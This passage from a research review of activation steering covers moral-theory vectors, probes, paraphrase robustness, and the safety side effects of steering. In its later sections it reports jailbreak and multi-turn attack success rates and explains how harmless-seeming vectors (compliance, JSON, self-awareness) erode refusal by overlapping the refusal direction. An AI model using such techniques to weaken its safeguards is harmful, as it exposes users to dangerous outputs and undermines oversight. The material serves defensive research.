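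On its own, the shared component moved answers towards Kantian reasoning with a seventh to a third of the selectivity of prompting. Random vectors of the same length moved answers in the same direction with about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, because disturbing the model lowered the utilitarian score but not the Kantian one. The shared component's effect was clearly larger than that of random vectors only in OLMo. A Kantian vector tested without a utilitarian one could therefore appear to work partly because almost any edit moves answers towards Kantian reasoning.

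### Steering along the difference alone

One option is to remove the shared component and steer only along d, which separates the two theories. Yuan and colleagues also use a direction that separates them, although they find it differently and edit many layers. In Xu and Sun's models, this kind of direction at its natural length recovered about a tenth of the selectivity that prompting achieved. A random vector as long as the full theory vectors did equally well, so this result is not evidence of control over the theory.

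Steering along the difference worked better at larger doses. Within the limits on lost coherence and factual accuracy, it recovered a quarter to four tenths of prompting's selectivity, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length. At eight times the vector's natural length, it recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen but damaged the answers too much, and OLMo wrote until it reached the output limit. Even the moderate gains depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the edits towards the Kantian end of this direction at or below zero in every model except Qwen.

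The gap doesn't seem to come from a poor estimate of the direction. Xu and Sun took the exact difference between a situation's activations under the two theory instructions and added it back on that same situation. This worked no better than adding the average difference from other situations. They also replaced the state of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the state it has when the prompt contains a theory instruction. This reproduced the next-token probabilities that the instruction produces, but the full answers recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity. In Llama, the Kantian and utilitarian replacements led to the same answer in 9 of 16 cases.

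The likely explanation is that an instruction stays in the prompt, where attention heads can access it at every layer for each word of the answer, while these edits change only one position or one layer. The replacement experiment is also weak because every answer in the published example opens with the word "Decision", and getting the probabilities of that word right would do little to determine the reasoning that follows. Edits trained to imitate the instruction might do better, but Xu and Sun did not test any.

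They also tested no SAE features, which might isolate a theory more cleanly. Such features are hard to find from existing vectors. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT into SAE features. The features for the named concept were among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Steering with a feature labelled "Kantian" would thus be a different edit from steering with a Kantian vector, and would need its own comparison with a rival.

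### Overlap in other moral directions

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked for ethical theories using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. They trained a probe for each of the five categories of the ETHICS benchmark (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality) in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, then tested each probe on the other categories. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue questions, while the commonsense probe was 51% accurate on justice questions, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers argue that if the model had only a single direction for good and bad, every probe should transfer about equally well.

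Another possible explanation is that the probes transfer well between questions of similar form, since each category has its own question, such as whether a scenario is just or whether a behaviour reflects a certain trait. The researchers' later checks support this. When they reworded the situations without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. Steering along the probe directions changed how often a model chose option A over option B but did not make its moral judgments more accurate. Gao and colleagues had seen answer letters affect steering in a similar way.

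The same probes gave a measure of internal conflict. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes assign to the positive answer, then

conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(2|p_d − 0.5|, 2|p_u − 0.5|)

With p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Disagreement between two unsure probes produces a low conflict score. When the models answered each question ten times, higher conflict correlated with less consistent answers (0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B). Difficult questions could easily cause both, and Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

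Moral foundations appear to overlap much less than the two theories do. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six foundations (the usual five and liberty) to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. In the base model OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the probe directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. By the formula above, a cosine of 0.26 leaves 37% of the squared length for the specific component. The true overlap could be larger, because each probe had 64 training examples in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and noise makes directions look less alike than they are. The sentences contain no instructions, so a request to apply a framework cannot add a shared component to these directions. The lower overlap therefore fits Xu and Sun's explanation that the shared component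 in their vectors comes from how they built them.

The competing-target test would be easy to run on the foundation vectors of Yu and colleagues. Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all fourteen of their models, and the test would compare how much each of the two vectors raises the loyalty score. The test is still needed when the cosine is low, because directions that look distinct can have similar effects. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that, in 13 open models, each of six moral systems had its own direction, but the directions could substitute for one another when the researchers edited the model. The researchers interpret the space these directions share as endorsement, or how far the model approves of something, whereas Xu and Sun's shared component looks like a request. This difference could come from how the vectors were built.

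Concept vectors outside ethics also move related concepts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studied mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. At high strength, uncentred vectors built against a general sample of mathematics made the model write in the style of a derivation, whatever the concept. Centring, which subtracts the average of a set of vectors from each one and so leaves d and −d for two theory vectors, helped here too. In the larger model, centred vectors moved their own concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts on non-mathematical prompts. But on texts about a narrower concept, the vector for the broader concept it belongs to moved many other concepts more than the broader concept itself, which typically ranked between 17th and 48th of 136.

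### When dose and addition stop being predictable

A vector can always be split arithmetically into s and d, but its effect need not be the sum of their effects. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives two counterexamples in ordinary language models. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. At each strength the vector steers only towards that strength's task, so increasing the strength does not produce more of the same concept. In the second, two vectors each steer well towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

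Hewitt found these vectors by optimization, so they show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Averages of real activations might behave better if they were more natural, but Hewitt sees no reason to regard them, or SAE directions, that way and challenges anyone who does to define "natural". Abootorabi and colleagues found more orderly side effects for averaged and SAE-based vectors than for optimized ones, which is some reason to expect averages to behave regularly, but far from a guarantee.

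Xu and Sun tested directly whether the effects of their own averaged vectors add. If they do, the Kantian vector's selectivity for Kantian ethics plus the utilitarian vector's selectivity for utilitarianism should equal the selectivity of the difference between the two vectors. This held within the margin of error except for the OLMo vectors built from instructions that only name a theory, where the sum was about three times the difference vector's selectivity.

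## Rule and consequence framings, and what survives new wording

Vectors for two ethical theories may be nearly interchangeable even if a model clearly distinguishes different ways of posing moral questions. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction that separates questions framed around a rule from questions framed around consequences. Shi avoids the terms "deontological" and "utilitarian" because a model's activations can differ between two ways of asking without the model having adopted a moral theory. There is strong evidence that the framing can be read from the activations, weaker evidence that the direction controls answers in the way its name suggests, and little evidence on whether either result holds under new wording.

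### Crossing framing with verdict

If rule-framed questions more often had the answer "unacceptable", a direction for rule framing might be a direction for disapproval. Shi therefore used a 2×2 design, in which each question invokes either a rule or consequences and the correct answer is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Each of the four combinations has 180 training and 60 test questions. The scenarios come from the ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101 datasets. Rule-framed questions typically begin "Given the social rule that", and consequence-framed ones "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved".

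The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Shi trained two linear probes on the residual stream at the last prompt token, one to predict the framing and one to predict the correct verdict, then used the probes' weights as dense vectors. At layer 10 of Qwen, the training questions' positions along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict, while their positions along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The two sets of positions correlated with each other at 0.03. The other two models gave similar results.

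Shi concludes that the models don't place framing and verdict on a single scale of strictness. This seems right, but the design makes low correlations easy to get. Framing and verdict are unrelated in the training questions, so information about one doesn't help a probe predict the other. Probes for any two unrelated properties that a model encodes would probably show similarly low correlations.

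### Steering changes the verdict

Shi tested the framing direction's effect by adding it to the last prompt token in Qwen at a dose of 0.14. The logit readout compared the probabilities of "acceptable" and "yes" with those of "unacceptable" and "no".

| Framing and correct answer | Direction added or subtracted | Mean shift towards "acceptable" (log-odds) | Cohen's d | Share moving the other way |
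|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, acceptable | Added | +2.03 | 1.03 | 15% |
| Rule, unacceptable | Added | +2.88 | 1.66 | 5% |
| Consequence, acceptable | Subtracted | −0.64 | −0.40 | 35% |
| Consequence, unacceptable | Subtracted | −1.38 | −1.14 | 13% |

*The last column is an estimate that assumes the shifts follow a bell curve.*

Cohen's d here is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it measures how consistent the shift is across questions, not how many answers change. A shift of 2.03 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by 7.6, which raises a probability of 5% to only 29%. The unsteered probability of "acceptable" was below 10% in 59% of the test questions, so steering raised accuracy only from 61.3% to 65.0%, or by about nine of the 240 questions.

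Part of the shift would have occurred with any vector. At two thirds of the dose, the framing direction moved answers by 1.72 on average, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. Shi reports that adding the framing direction made "acceptable" more likely in all four groups, and suggests that assistant training has taught the model to associate rules with permission. The direction may therefore mainly push the model towards approval. Shi measured only verdicts, so the steering results don't show whether the model's reasons became more rule-based.

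The paper's separate sweep over layers is also inconsistent with its table. At layer 10 and the same strength, the sweep reports shifts of −1.08 and −0.08 for the two rule-framed groups, and +0.92 and +1.21 for the consequence-framed ones. If the direction had the opposite sign in the sweep, the rule-framed results would agree with the table, but the consequence-framed results would then conflict with it. Even the sign of the effect is therefore uncertain.

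### Thirty-two new questions

Shi wrote 32 more questions, half moral and half legal, using phrasings that don't appear in the training sources. The table compares the activation probe with three methods that use only the text.

| Method for identifying the framing | Benchmark test | New questions | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 | 24 |
| Classifier using single words | 1.000 | 0.500 | 16 |
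| Classifier using word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 | 14 |
| Activation probe, layer 10 | 1.000 | 0.594 | 19 |

Random guessing would get 19 or more right about 19% of the time, so the new questions provide no good evidence that the probe recognizes the framing in unfamiliar wording. Guessing would match or beat the keyword list's 24 less than 1% of the time. The probe's lead over the stronger word-based classifier is 0.094, or three questions. Shi gives it as 0.156, which is the lead over the weaker one. A test would need about 220 questions to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 0.594 from guessing.

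Shi also trained probes on three of the four source datasets at a time and tested each probe on the dataset left out. Accuracy was 0.90 to 1.00 for three of the datasets but 0.517 (31 out of 60) for the deontology part of ETHICS. Shi highlights an average of 0.967, which excludes this failure. Including it lowers the average to 0.854. Shi attributes the failure to wording, because both framings in that source begin with the same excuse. The labels may also contribute. In the published examples, the rule-framed question is whether an excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule. The consequence-framed question is whether circumstances make an action acceptable "despite the general prohibition", which mentions a rule but no outcomes.

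### Ten conflict pairs

In ten pairs of the new questions, the same scenario has opposite correct answers under the two framings. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a 10-year-old and a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient counts as acceptable if the doctor must follow first come, first served, and as unacceptable if the emphasis is on the years of life the child would gain.

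Steering raised the number of correct rule-framed answers from 4 to 7 out of 10. It changed none of the consequence-framed answers, which stayed at 8 out of 10 correct, even though it moved them by 2.61 on average. Shi argues that a general push towards approval would have flipped answers under both framings, but a uniform push flips only answers close to the boundary. A shift of 2.61 would flip an answer that starts at −1 but not one that starts at −4, and Shi concedes that the model was confident about the consequence-framed questions. The sample is also very small. If three flips fell at random among the 20 questions, all three would be rule-framed about 11% of the time.

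### Why a failed probe doesn't mean failed steering

The probe's poor score on new wording doesn't imply that steering along its direction would fail there, because the score also depends on a threshold that steering doesn't use. The probe predicts "rule" when v · h + b is positive, where v is the direction, h is the activation and b is a fixed offset. Steering only adds a multiple of v to h. Suppose b is 0 and v · h averages +2 for rule-framed questions and −2 for consequence-framed ones. If new wording adds 3 to both, the averages become +5 and +1. The probe then classifies nearly every question as rule-framed and scores about 50%, although the gap between the framings is still 4.

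Even if the gap did vanish, steering might still work, just as some SAE features steer towards a concept without responding to it in the input. The conflict pairs hint at this, since their shift of 2.61 on new wording is similar to the shifts on rule-framed benchmark questions. However, Shi reports no results for random directions on those pairs, so the effect may not be specific to the framing direction.

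Simple word tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, provide clearer evidence. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested dense vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector produced correct answers that the standard method, reading intermediate activations through the model's output layer, could not recover. A small nonlinear network recovered the answer in five of these ten cases. In three other combinations, reading worked but steering failed. These tasks have definite answers and moral framings don't, but these mismatches show that a probe's result on new wording can't replace a steering test.

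### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how reliably steering works. The researchers built dense vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets, including ones about endorsing utilitarianism and deontology, and mostly used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation between inputs depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "yes" or "no", even though the researchers had balanced these in the training data.

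They also tested the vectors after adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a statement that the model does or doesn't subscribe to deontology. Across datasets, the strength of steering on the original prompts correlated with its strength on the changed ones at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Datasets therefore tended to keep their ranking, but steering was weaker on average after the change, particularly in Qwen. Steering also transferred less well when the instruction changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. These instructions push the model towards or away from the target, so this test differs from paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning fixed.

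In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a pre-filled answer. They tested the vectors on 36 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat. All seven types worked about equally well on average, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 when built from different prompts, so two vectors can point in very different directions and still be about equally effective.

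Two measurements predicted which behaviours would be steerable. One was d′, which Hundia and colleagues also used to rank layers. The other was the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences that went into it:

agreement = average of cos(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, v)

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two answers to item i. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents few of them well. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Researchers could calculate the agreement for a moral vector before steering with it.

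### Tests with rephrased prompts

Steering can still work when a prompt is reworded, at least outside ethics. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to stop models from judging a logical argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In Llama-3.2-1B, a dense vector raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and cut the measured bias from 44 points to 6. They then kept the vector but drew the instructions at random from a set rephrased by GPT-4.5. Steering still helped in this model, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, though the best strength changed somewhat. The arguments kept their fixed form, so this was an easier test than Shi's new questions. Results on two other reasoning tasks were mixed. On ProntoQA, for example, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in the Llama model but fell from 62.2% to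 52.2% in Gemma.

In Nadaf's word tasks, vectors built from one of eight question templates usually worked on the other seven. For antonyms in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 74% on both the original template and the others. For translation into Spanish, it fell from 83% on the original template to 66% on the others. Other behaviours transfer less evenly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that transfer to a new task depends on how naturally the trait fits the task. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) finds that similarity between vectors doesn't reliably predict which will transfer.

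Very few studies test whether the effects of moral and value steering survive new wording, and no published study seems to apply a fixed moral vector to matched paraphrases of the same dilemmas. The closest is probably *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which tests vectors for Schwartz's values with three prompt templates, questionnaires in four more languages and written dilemmas. However, it averages the scores over the templates, which can hide a vector's failure on one of them.

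Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, steered how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to morally relevant details, such as whether a person in danger is a stranger or a relative. Their dense vectors worked on 32 held-out scenarios, which shows transfer to new situations, but they acknowledge that they did not include a control with morally irrelevant changes. They built the vectors only from questions with answers labelled A and B, a format in which Gao and colleagues found that steering can follow the letters rather than the content of the answers.

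### What a sound paraphrase test would need

A good test would fix the vector, layer and dose on one set of scenarios, then apply them unchanged to held-out scenarios, each reworded several ways without altering any morally relevant fact. Across 22 unsteered models, Sauter and Schirmer's small contextual changes mostly raised the probability of breaking a moral rule by 5 to 15 percentage points, so a careless paraphrase could easily produce or hide a steering effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) involves no steering but offers a usable procedure. One language model rewrote 285 moral questions, and two others independently checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and changed the wording. This left 262 questions.

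Each wording also needs its own unsteered baseline, because paraphrasing alone can change a model's answers. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing political statements reversed a model's position. Comparisons across wordings should therefore use the steered score minus the unsteered score for each wording. Random vectors and a vector for a competing theory should be tested on the same rewrites.

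If the effect shrinks, the vector may have failed to transfer, or the new wording may be hard to steer with any vector. A ratio from Tan and colleagues helps to separate these explanations:

relative steerability = (effect of the old vector on the new wording) / (effect of a vector built from the new wording)

Suppose a vector shifts answers by 2.0 on the old wording and 1.2 on the new, while a vector built from the new wording shifts answers to that wording by 1.5. The old vector loses 40% of its effect, but its relative steerability is 0.8 (1.2 / 1.5), so much of the loss comes from the new wording being harder to steer. The results should also include the share of inputs that move the wrong way, since the average shift can be positive even when many do.

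The test would also have to vary the answer format and include free text. When Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors to two Llama-2 models, the refusal vector strongly changed multiple-choice scores but did not increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector showed the opposite pattern, with a larger effect on written answers than on multiple-choice scores.

The number of scenarios matters most for the test's sample size, because several rewrites of one scenario are not independent evidence. If shifts vary between scenarios about as much as Shi's did, with a standard deviation of up to 2, estimating the average shift to within 0.5 in either direction would take about 60 scenarios. Ten scenarios would give a margin of about 1.2. Passing the test would show only that a vector's effect survives neutral rewording, not that it survives adversarial prompts.

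## Steered models under adversarial prompts, and what safety steering costs

Adversarial prompts are usually designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In the main experiments that test steered models with such prompts, the steering targets refusal, honesty and everyday traits rather than moral theories, so the results apply to moral edits only by analogy. Some experiments test whether steering can protect a model, and others test whether steering for an unrelated purpose makes it easier to attack.

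### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified SAE features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. Their SAE had 24,576 features and was applied to the residual stream after layer 6 of 32. They found candidates by giving the model one plainly dangerous request and listing the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature separately at 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe requests that includes adversarial ones. Feature 22373 increased refusals most, so they used it in their main experiments.

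| Phi-3 Mini | Unsteered | Safety system prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Clamp at 12, flagged prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% | – |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
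| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 65.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Clamping at 12 made the model refuse nearly all unsafe prompts, but also two thirds of the safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates measures how well the model separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. It was 52 points without steering, 50 with the clamp at 10, and 28 with the clamp at 12. Much of the increase in unsafe prompts refused therefore came from the model refusing more prompts of both kinds.

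O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the steered model's lower scores came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose answer C far more often than the other letters. Accuracy fell in every subject group, including mathematics. Passing activations through the SAE without steering lowered the MMLU score by only 2.3 points and slightly raised the other two scores, so steering caused most of the loss.

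The side effects of steering depend on the feature. Clamping another refusal feature, number 20528, at 12 raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 79.1%, while the model refused only 19.5% of safe prompts. That gap of about 60 points is better than the unsteered model's. MMLU still fell to 57.5%, but GSM8K fell only to 76.9%. The researchers chose the feature in their main result for producing the most refusals, and choosing one for the best trade-off would probably have made that result less alarming. They also made the choice using a sample of the Wild Guard test set, so the refusal rates in the table are not fully held-out.

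The strength of the edit matters at least as much. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a new SAE. At a clamp of 1.5, the better of two features raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 72.8% and of safe ones from 3.1% to 6.9%. MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K did not fall. Between clamps of 2 and 3, refusals of unsafe prompts rose by a further 6 points, but GSM8K fell from 76.6% to 7.1%. A mild edit therefore had only small side effects in this model, but the range of usable strengths was narrow.

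The clamp strength needed to defend the model also varies with the attack. Against one automated attack on Phi-3 Mini, clamping both refusal features at 4 cut the success rate from 53.8% to 13.0% and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points. Against another, clamping feature 22373 at 4 cut the rate only from 91.4% to 86.9%. Reducing it to 10% required a clamp of 12, which nearly halves the MMLU score.

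The results from conversations of up to ten turns with an attacking model are less reliable. On average, the safety system prompt protected the model slightly better than the strongest clamp did, with almost no loss on the benchmarks. But in a second set of runs, apparently with the same system prompt, the attacks succeeded 71% of the time on average instead of 29%. The researchers attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Because the runs vary so much, the drop from 56% to 33% under steering is weak evidence that steering protects the model.

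### A philosophy feature with similar costs

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the drop in performance was specific to refusal by amplifying feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. When a user asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the steered model said "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing" had created them. Benchmark scores also fell, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The researchers conclude that the losses come from the limits of feature steering in general, not from a conflict between safety and capability.

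One extra feature is only limited evidence for this, and it was not completely unrelated, since it came from the same list of 52 features that fired during a refusal. In the 250-prompt search, clamping it cut refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5% to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones from 5.8% to 30%. The two edits are at least comparable in size. All decoder directions in this SAE have the same length, so clamping two inactive features at the same value moves the residual stream by the same distance. Random directions of that length would have been a better control. A large drop in MMLU is also not inevitable, since the SAE directions of Yu and colleagues lowered it far less at the doses they used.

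### Steering only when a classifier flags the prompt

Most requests to a model are harmless, so a defence that edits every answer often worsens performance without making the model safer. Conditional steering applies the edit only when some signal indicates that it is needed. O'Brien and colleagues used a separate classifier to label each prompt as safe or unsafe, and clamped the refusal feature at 12 only for prompts labelled unsafe. As the last column of the table shows, the benchmark scores returned almost to normal, and the gap between refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts grew to 77 points, the largest of any setting.

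The classifier deserves most of the credit. Suppose that it flags a share f of the unsafe prompts, and that the flagged prompts are otherwise typical. Then

0.583(1 − f) + 0.960f = 0.859

which gives f ≈ 0.73. A system that sent a fixed refusal in reply to every flagged prompt would turn down 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.583, or about 89% of unsafe prompts, without any steering. By the same reasoning, it would refuse about 11% of safe prompts, compared with 9% for conditional steering. The edit would be more useful on borderline prompts, where an automatic refusal is too blunt. The researchers suggest this use but did not test it.

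The test also favoured the classifier, because the same team created it and the Wild Guard benchmark, and the classifier judged whether answers to that benchmark were refusals. The test covered only single-turn prompts. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attackers can fool classifiers, which would keep the edit from switching on.

They also tried multiplying the refusal feature's activation instead of clamping it, so that steering changed the model only where the feature was already active. With large enough factors, MMLU scores still dropped sharply, so the feature must be slightly active on ordinary exam questions. Its activity alone is therefore not a reliable sign of a harmful prompt.

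### Choosing features by how often they fire

O'Brien and colleagues found their features by trial and error. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, instead calculates which features to edit from how often they fire on different texts. If a feature fires with probability p on one set of texts and q on another, its contribution to the difference between the sets is

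j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability p. When p and q are equal, j is zero. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, it is about 0.15 bits. The sum over all features is the divergence between the two sets.

For the safety test, one set held harmful answers to dangerous requests and the other held harmless answers to such requests. The method looks for the vector v that, in small amounts, moves the model's firing rates away from the first set and towards the second as fast as possible. Adding a little of v changes a feature's firing rate roughly in proportion to

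p(1 − p)(wᵢ · v)

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder weights. For a feature that fires half the time, p(1 − p) is 0.25, and for one that fires 1% of the time it is about 0.01. The same push therefore changes the first feature's rate about 25 times as much, which is one reason why the features that best distinguish harmful from harmless answers are not always the best ones to edit. Of the ten most influential features that the method chose, only four fired on safety-related content or on words of compliance or refusal. The other six tended to fire on phrases that manage a conversation, such as "Thank you for sharing".

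Morise steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten features at a middle layer. It tested the model on jailbreak prompts but did not use them to build the steering vector. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5 on eleven aspects of safety. The average score was 4.61 without steering and 4.83 with Morise, while the other steering methods averaged 4.70 to 4.79. Fluency rose from 4.76 to 4.99.

This is a modest gain on a model that already scored above 4 on every aspect. The main results don't include the rate of refusals on harmless requests or scores on capability benchmarks, so they don't show whether the method avoids the side effects that O'Brien and colleagues found. Fluency scores are a poor substitute for these measures, because a short, polite refusal is both safe and fluent.

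### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

Steering can affect safety even when its purpose is unrelated. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six assistant models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They built dense vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured how often the steered models gave harmful answers to requests from a standard benchmark.

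In Qwen2.5-14B, steering towards self-awareness raised the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42% on plain requests, and to 80% when a simple attack was added. The increase without an attack was an extreme case, since vectors typically changed the rate on plain requests by less than 15 points. Under two simple fixed-template attacks, increases often exceeded 30 points and reached 57. Other vectors lowered the attacks' success rate by as much as 50 points.

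A trait's name did not reliably predict whether steering with its vector would make a model more or less safe. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models answer harmful requests more often, as one might expect of a more agreeable model. But vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for hostility to LGBTQ people made models more resistant to such requests.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. One reduces refusals of harmless requests, and the other makes the model answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. The researchers built both from harmless data and tested them in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. Both had the intended effect. Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, for example, and the rate of valid JSON rose by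 6 to 13 percentage points across the three models.

Both vectors also made all three models answer more harmful requests. On 400 such requests with no attack, the compliance vector raised Llama-3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was tiny, since Llama-3 had refused only 2% of harmless prompts before steering. The JSON vector raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%, which is more surprising because that vector was designed to change formatting, not refusal.

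Attacks also succeeded more often against the steered models. One adaptive attack, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded on 77% of requests against unsteered Llama-2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The success rates of two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 percentage points, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest increase is only two more successes.

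Xiong and colleagues cite *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), in which Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with random directions or with directions taken from SAE features can also break a model's safety training.

### How a vector for something else can affect refusal

Li and colleagues explain the effect by how a steering vector aligns with the model's refusal direction. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on this one direction in the residual stream, along which harmful and harmless requests differ. A vector for another trait may point partly along it or partly against it. For each vector, they measured the cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the change in an attack's success rate per unit of steering strength. The correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models and close to zero in Qwen2.5-3B.

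The fitted line for Qwen2.5-14B has a slope of −181, so even a small overlap with the refusal direction can have a large effect. A vector with a cosine of −0.1 to that direction would raise the success rate by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to it. These correlations come from the attack that showed the clearest pattern, and the reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model.

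A direct test gives better evidence of cause. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, then

v′ = v − (r · v)r

is the same steering vector with the overlap removed. Li and colleagues found that this consistently reduced the vectors' effect on attack success. One could treat a vector for care or utilitarianism in the same way before using it, and then check that it still has its intended moral effect. That check matters because concern about harm may be part of what the refusal direction encodes.

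Overlap probably explains only part of the effect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction. On the line for Qwen2.5-14B, that corresponds to about 3 points per unit of strength. If random directions have larger effects than this, a general disturbance of the model must also contribute. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive, because the line steepens with size among the Qwen models. But they did not normalize the vectors' lengths, so the amount of steering per unit of strength may have differed between models.

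Xiong and colleagues describe the problem as a loss of safety margin. Suppose a model refuses when a harmfulness score, w · h, is above zero, and steering changes the score by α(w · v). If a request scores 3 and steering subtracts 2, the model still refuses, so a test without attacks would not reveal the lost margin. But an attack that lowers the score by 1.5 would fail against the original model, leaving a score of 1.5, and succeed against the steered one, leaving −0.5. This would explain why a steered model can look safe on plain requests and still be much easier to attack.

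Their evidence for such a shift is weak. They used t-SNE to map layer 30 activations in two dimensions and drew a boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Steering moved 61% of harmful requests across the boundary with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. But t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours while distorting distances, so crossing the boundary on the map may not reflect a meaningful shift in the full space. The two percentages are also nearly equal, although the compliance vector had the larger effect on harmful answers.

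They also found that steering changed next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training seems to act mainly on these tokens, and a model that doesn't open with a refusal tends not to refuse later. This is compatible with the geometric account, since an edit that overlaps with the refusal direction would show up first in those opening words. As a remedy, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts in the data they used to build the compliance vector. In preliminary tests, this made the steered model more robust and kept the benefit on harmless requests.

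### Restoring honesty under hostile instructions

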